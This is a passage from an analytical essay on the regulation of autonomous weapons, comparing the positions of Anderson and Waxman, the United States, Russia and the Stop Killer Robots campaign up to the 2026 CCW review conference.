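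Another worry, which Goose shared, is that safer wars will be easier to start. The professors call this worry "morally and practically misconceived". They say that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to restrain politicians holds those people hostage. People made the same complaint about drones and high-altitude bombing. They add that some wars are worth fighting, for example to stop atrocities, and that the amount of war depends far more on politics and diplomacy than on any particular weapon.

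The hostage argument has force against anyone who would deny soldiers a safer weapon purely as a deterrent. It doesn't remove the worry that safer weapons lead to more fighting, because deaths in a war that would not otherwise have happened also matter. Drones would be the natural test, but Anderson and Waxman mention them only to show that the objection is old.

Human Rights Watch has another version that avoids the hostage argument. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer have to fear that. In this case, the soldiers' ability to disobey protects civilians, and preserving that ability doesn't require keeping soldiers in danger.

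### National rules first, shared standards later

The professors don't want to leave the weapons alone. They list dangers that campaigners would recognize: governments that ignore the law, autonomous systems that interact in ways nobody predicted, and supervisors who have no real chance to intervene. They reject the idea of waiting until the technology arrives, and accept that autonomous weapons may need special regulation. Their plan starts in Washington and moves outward:

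1. The United States writes its own principles, based on distinction and proportionality, and lawyers take part from the research stage. If they come in later, the government will already have spent so much that a weapons review may only justify what exists.
2. Engineers, lawyers and commanders settle practical questions, such as how certain a system must be of a target before it fires.
3. The government publishes its policies, its review procedures and the measures it uses. It keeps detailed test results from adversaries but should be ready to share them with allies.
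4. NATO members and advanced Asian allies develop common standards through talks among officials and experts. One model is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts worked out how existing law applies to cyberwarfare.
5. These standards might eventually become the basis for export controls.

The professors concede that the third step goes against the instincts of every defense ministry. Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought it unrealistic to expect governments to give up their secrecy, and doubted that non-binding standards would restrain anyone under the pressure of war. They thought the weapons would probably be in use by the time norms had formed. In 2019 Wareham again rejected such standards as a substitute for new law.

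In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, proposed national moratoria and a high-level international panel. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson and Waxman praised Heyns for presenting the other side better than most ban advocates, but objected to the UN, and especially its human rights office, leading the process. They thought standards would carry more weight if they came from the states building the technology. They expected a moratorium, like a ban, to have trouble defining its subject and attracting the states that matter. Their approach may be realistic about power, but it gives the first say to the governments with the most to gain from permissive rules.

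By 2017 Anderson and Waxman were more open to a treaty. They wrote that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the CCW, but only after a long period of "gestation" within and among national militaries. The treaty would then mostly record what states had already agreed in practice. They moved further from the campaign on human control, wanting rules that were neutral between human and machine and favored whichever did less harm. They granted that there is something morally troubling about a machine deciding to kill, but thought this concern should give way if the machine clearly killed fewer people.

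### How the gradual route has gone

The Pentagon took the first step in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and calls for testing and training. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) credited the United States with the first public policy on these weapons, and interpreted it as prohibiting their use for five to ten years, with some loopholes. Anderson and Waxman thought the directive assumed that autonomy could be a legitimate aim in weapon design.

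The revised directive of January 2023 supports Anderson and Waxman's case. It kept the standard of human judgment and did not ban weapons just for being autonomous. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is in an exempt category, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in The Hague in February 2023, is the closest thing to the shared norms Anderson and Waxman hoped for. States that endorse it say they will use military AI in line with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. By the end of 2024,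 more than 50 states had endorsed it, including many American allies but not Russia or China. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons.

So a large group of friendly states has agreed on general principles, which is less than the professors wanted. They wrote in 2017 that the laws of war already supplied the general principles, and that concrete technical details were missing, such as reliability standards that engineers could measure. The declaration contains little about such standards. Allied militaries may have agreed on more in private, but outsiders can't check.

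Secrecy affects weapons reviews as well. Human Rights Watch reported in 2016 that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that none was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a weapon. The professors say that Pentagon lawyers have rejected several weapons, including some cyberweapons, but they learned this from private interviews. Even reviews that work well can't reassure other countries if the results stay secret.

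Policies can also be withdrawn, as the campaign warned in 2017. In their 2013 paper, the professors present American policy on cluster munitions as a model of how a country can set standards without a treaty. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in November 2017.

The campaign has no better record, since the Geneva talks, which began in 2014, have produced no binding rules. But its goal is at least clear enough that everyone can see it has failed so far. The professors never said how anyone would know that the period of gestation was over, so a government that doesn't want a treaty can always say it is still too early.

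## States that say existing law is enough

Governments can do something that Arkin, Anderson and Waxman can't: they can stop a treaty. Those that oppose one in Geneva mostly argue that existing law is enough. American and Russian papers supply the steps of the argument:

1. The laws of war apply to every weapon, including weapons that nobody had imagined when states wrote the rules.
2. The duties fall on people and states, so a weapon doesn't need to understand proportionality as long as the person using it does.
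3. States review new weapons before fielding them, and reject any that nobody could use lawfully.
4. If an attack breaks the law anyway, commanders and states remain responsible for it.
5. A treaty would therefore add little, and it might block weapons that spare civilians.

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States cited a conclusion that CCW experts had reached by consensus in 2019, that the law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". This is a good answer to Wareham's remark that the laws of war were written for humans, because the United States agrees with her and thinks that is why those laws still work.

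The argument is less convincing for a weapon that searches for a long time. Bonnie Docherty argued in Human Rights Watch's 2014 *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* that someone must judge proportionality at the time of the attack, not at launch. A commander who finds a road empty at noon doesn't know who will be on it at six. The United States answers that commanders must take feasible precautions, such as limiting where and when the weapon operates or monitoring it. The campaign wants much the same limits, but the American position lets the commander decide how strict they should be.

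The third step depends on the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers also apply existing law, so if it lets an army use sensors to hunt enemy soldiers, they will approve a weapon that does so. Docherty thought reviews could support a ban by showing when a technology was about to violate it, but couldn't replace one.

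### No new law, not yet, or not binding

Opponents of a treaty hold positions that sound alike but leave different amounts of room for compromise.

Russia takes the firmest position. It told the CCW's expert group in 2021 that the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for highly autonomous weapons. In 2023, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*, it opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium, a position that would rule out Arkin's proposal as well as Wareham's. According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, Russia's view as of 2026 is that humans must remain accountable for lethal force, but each state decides for itself how to ensure this. India also called existing law sufficient in 2021, and Israel was saying the same by November 2026.

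The American position has shifted. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. By September 2020, the United States wanted experts to clarify what the law requires by looking at how militaries had already used autonomous functions (*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles*, 2020). A year later, an American official proposed a non-binding code of conduct. In March 2023, the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty. In its 2024 submission, the United States said the experts should clarify the law and then see whether any gaps remained, which left open the possibility of new law.

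In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States was less open. It called a treaty unnecessary and asked for five more years of work on a non-binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The clarification it had urged in 2020 would therefore continue into 2031.

Britain seems to object less to rules on autonomous weapons than to making those rules binding. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing "Draft Articles" that, like the treaty the campaign wants, prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. But most of what the articles prohibit is already illegal, such as weapons designed to target civilians or bound to cause excessive civilian harm. They could still allow a weapon that seeks out enemy soldiers.

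The United States also rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". It argues that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends has control but exercises hardly any judgment. But the word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude such token operators. Its second argument is that software can take control away from a person and still carry out what that person wants, as when an Air Force system pulls a plane out of a dive before it hits the ground. This is a better objection, though saving a pilot who wants to live is a much easier case than choosing whom to kill.

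### Wareham's reply in September 2020

Wareham addressed the existing-law argument on 24 September 2020, in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE, or Group of Governmental Experts, is the CCW body that handles the subject. She said the regulatory response depended on whether existing law could address all the serious concerns about removing human control. She added that after more than seven years of talks, states still had many doubts that it could.

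She then rejected the substitutes for a treaty that governments had proposed: compilations of existing law, promises of transparency, and collections of best practices for weapons reviews. "These are not the answer," she said, and it was premature to start on them. She didn't mention the American paper urging further clarification, which had come out three weeks earlier, but this is about as close as she came to answering the US argument point by point.

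She also dismissed the CCW's guiding principles as insufficient. States had agreed on 11 of them by 2019, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that accountability can't pass to machines. Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that the principles referred to "crafting potential policy measures" but contained none. Russia treats the same principles as a foundation for its view that no new law is needed.

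Wareham was partly right about the substitutes, because none of them would oblige a government to do anything. But it is odd to call a treaty urgent and a compilation of existing law premature, because the treaty's negotiators would need to know that law. She probably worried that the compilation would take the treaty's place. When Portugal suggested a compilation in 2021, several opponents of a treaty took up the idea, and the Philippines called it a distraction.

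### Whether disagreement proves a gap

States' doubts are weak evidence that the law is inadequate. Two governments might consider a weapon that attacks any human shape inside a fenced enemy base. One says it is lawful because everyone inside is a combatant, and the other says it is unlawful because the weapon can't recognize surrender. They could disagree because the law is silent on the point, because its rule is too vague to decide it, or because the law is clear and one government is wrong.

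Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic (2021) made the more careful argument that disagreement reveals "dangerous confusion". They quoted a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that some states might use weapons that others consider illegal. This is a good case for clarifying the law, which the United States also wants, but it doesn't show that the clarification should be binding. The United States argues that non-binding rules are quicker to adopt and update, and don't create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty. Their weakness is that states that disagree about the law could each keep following their own interpretation.

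States don't have to prove a gap in existing law before they make new law. In the 1990s, they disagreed about whether existing law permitted blinding lasers, but they banned them anyway.

Some of what the campaign wants lies outside the laws of war. Those laws mainly govern how weapons are used, not whether anyone may develop or produce them, and they apply only in armed conflict, so they wouldn't cover police use of the same weapons. They also allow attacks on enemy soldiers who are still fighting, and have no general rule that a person must select each target. Banning autonomous weapons that target people would therefore require new law, even if states clarified existing law.

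Whether existing law has a gap depends on what someone thinks the law should forbid. Human Rights Watch appeals to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch says killing by machine offends both. Russia replied in 2025 that these principles can't be the sole ground for prohibiting a weapon. The United States reads them as favoring whichever technology best protects civilians, which is also the issue in Wareham's disagreement with Arkin.

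### An unlawful attack that nobody intended

Human Rights Watch says autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap". Treaty opponents say people and states would remain responsible, as they are now. A hypothetical case shows that each side is partly right.

An army buys a munition that searches roads for military trucks. In tests, it sometimes mistook buses with luggage on the roof for trucks. The manufacturer reported this, but a procurement official left the warning out of the manual. A commander launches the munition over a supply road, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The attack is unlawful even though nobody meant to kill them, because the army knew about the fault and failed to take a feasible precaution.

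The commander would probably not be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or at least recklessness. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to convict anyone who couldn't predict or control what the weapon did. This assessment would change if the commander had heard about the fault and knew that buses used the road. Under the Draft Articles, people may rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence, which depends on how well the weapon is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

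There is no basis for charging the programmer with a war crime, because the programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier, didn't want it to hit buses and helped report that it might. The victims' families might sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so in a foreign court and get access to secret software. American law often protects contractors who build what the government ordered. The official who cut the warning is perhaps most at fault, and the army could punish that person for negligence, but a war crimes conviction would again be difficult.

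The only party left to hold responsible is the state. The United States accepts in its submission that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do with autonomous weapons, so this state would owe reparation. But courts usually grant foreign states immunity, so the families would depend on their own government to press the claim.

Anderson and Waxman argued in 2013 that critics put too much weight on criminal trials. They said that prosecuting individuals is only one way to enforce the laws of war, that states and armies can answer for violations too, and that insisting on an individual culprit might block weapons that would save civilians. They have a point, because existing law already accepts that no one is criminally responsible for some wrongful deaths, such as when a pilot bombs a bus after an honest and reasonable mistake.

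Still, autonomy may make such cases more common. A soldier who knowingly shoots a man trying to surrender commits a crime, but if a munition hits him because of a software fault, there may be nobody with a guilty mind to prosecute. A treaty could help by making it unlawful to launch a weapon without understanding how it works, which would give the commander a reason to ask about the manual. It wouldn't ensure that every wrongful death led to a conviction. The United States suggests that automatic logs could improve accountability. In the bus case, they would show what the sensors detected, if the army released them.

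### Votes in New York and vetoes in Geneva

Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it. The second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, voted against this one, as did Russia and Israel.

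These votes could not bind the CCW, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and the CCW is a separate treaty whose members decide by consensus. A yes vote was also not always a vote for a treaty, as the American votes in 2023 and 2024 show. Russia objected even to the discussion. It said the resolution had an "unacceptable goal" when explaining its vote in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), and it has also called moving the subject out of the CCW counterproductive.

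### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023, CCW members told their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft report that August, saying it captured much of the discussion and the areas where states agreed. The United States and Russia then pushed for a weaker text at the final session. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report adopted in September didn't reflect all the progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

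States and the conference chair proposed several plans before the review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarized reporting by The Guardian. Britain didn't join the call. The chair suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol. France and Germany had joined the Irish call, but they also proposed, with Britain, negotiations that would leave the legal status open, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

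*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally. By midweek, the campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument.

The bargaining was over a few words. Russia wouldn't accept "negotiate", which suggests that governments have committed to producing an agreement. Delegates also argued over whether the instrument should "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This mattered at least as much as the instrument's legal status, because a binding protocol that merely codified existing law would give the campaign its treaty while conceding most of the existing-law states' argument.

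On Friday a draft proposed a "framework protocol", and the treaty's supporters then gave up one phrase after another. At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a commitment to "prohibitions and restrictions", but both were gone by half past three. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report in 2028.

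Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nakamitsu's more positive view has some basis, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just elements of one. But the United States had already offered to work on an instrument, provided it wasn't binding. The mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, which the United States could accept, though the timeline is two years instead of five.

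Washington had argued in the November working paper that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians and that hampering responsible innovation would defeat the CCW's humanitarian purpose. Russia had not publicly stated its position before the talks. Løvold reports, second-hand, that the head of its delegation said Moscow had given no instructions that would allow negotiations of any kind. That may be true, but Russia's long-standing view that the law needs no adaptation would explain its refusal to negotiate just as well.

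### Finding another forum

Wareham told delegates in 2020 that if they couldn't launch negotiations by the next review conference, it would "be time to find another forum". The conference didn't launch them in 2021, and most governments stayed in the CCW. The 2026 outcome makes leaving harder to justify, because a government that would rather wait can now cite the work due in 2028. The United States said in 2024 that it strongly opposed parallel initiatives that would undermine the CCW group.

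Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem must now take it to another forum. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had prepared for this in August 2026, when it advised governments to seek a CCW protocol but reminded them that they had other procedural options if consensus failed. Wareham doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the November result.

One option is a process run by willing states, like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Both processes allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, though negotiators never needed one. They were also fast, and states adopted the mine treaty less than a year after Canada launched the process. Campaigners took part almost as equals.

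Another option is the General Assembly, which negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has the UN's authority and would include the UN members outside the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) counts 66 of them. However, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic warned that the Assembly is slower, and campaigners had no access to the working groups that drafted the nuclear treaty. The Assembly adopted that treaty by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

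Neither forum could bind the United States or Russia without their consent. Supporters hope a ban would still influence them indirectly. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that the United States had used cluster munitions only once since other states agreed to ban them. But that restraint didn't extend to supplying the weapons, which the United States began sending to Ukraine in 2023.

Leaving would also let the treaty's supporters write the rules that the November text dropped. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, urged states to return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States in the CCW are unlikely to reach consensus on that ban. A smaller group could adopt it elsewhere, but it would bind only those states, so soldiers might still face such weapons from Russia or the United States.
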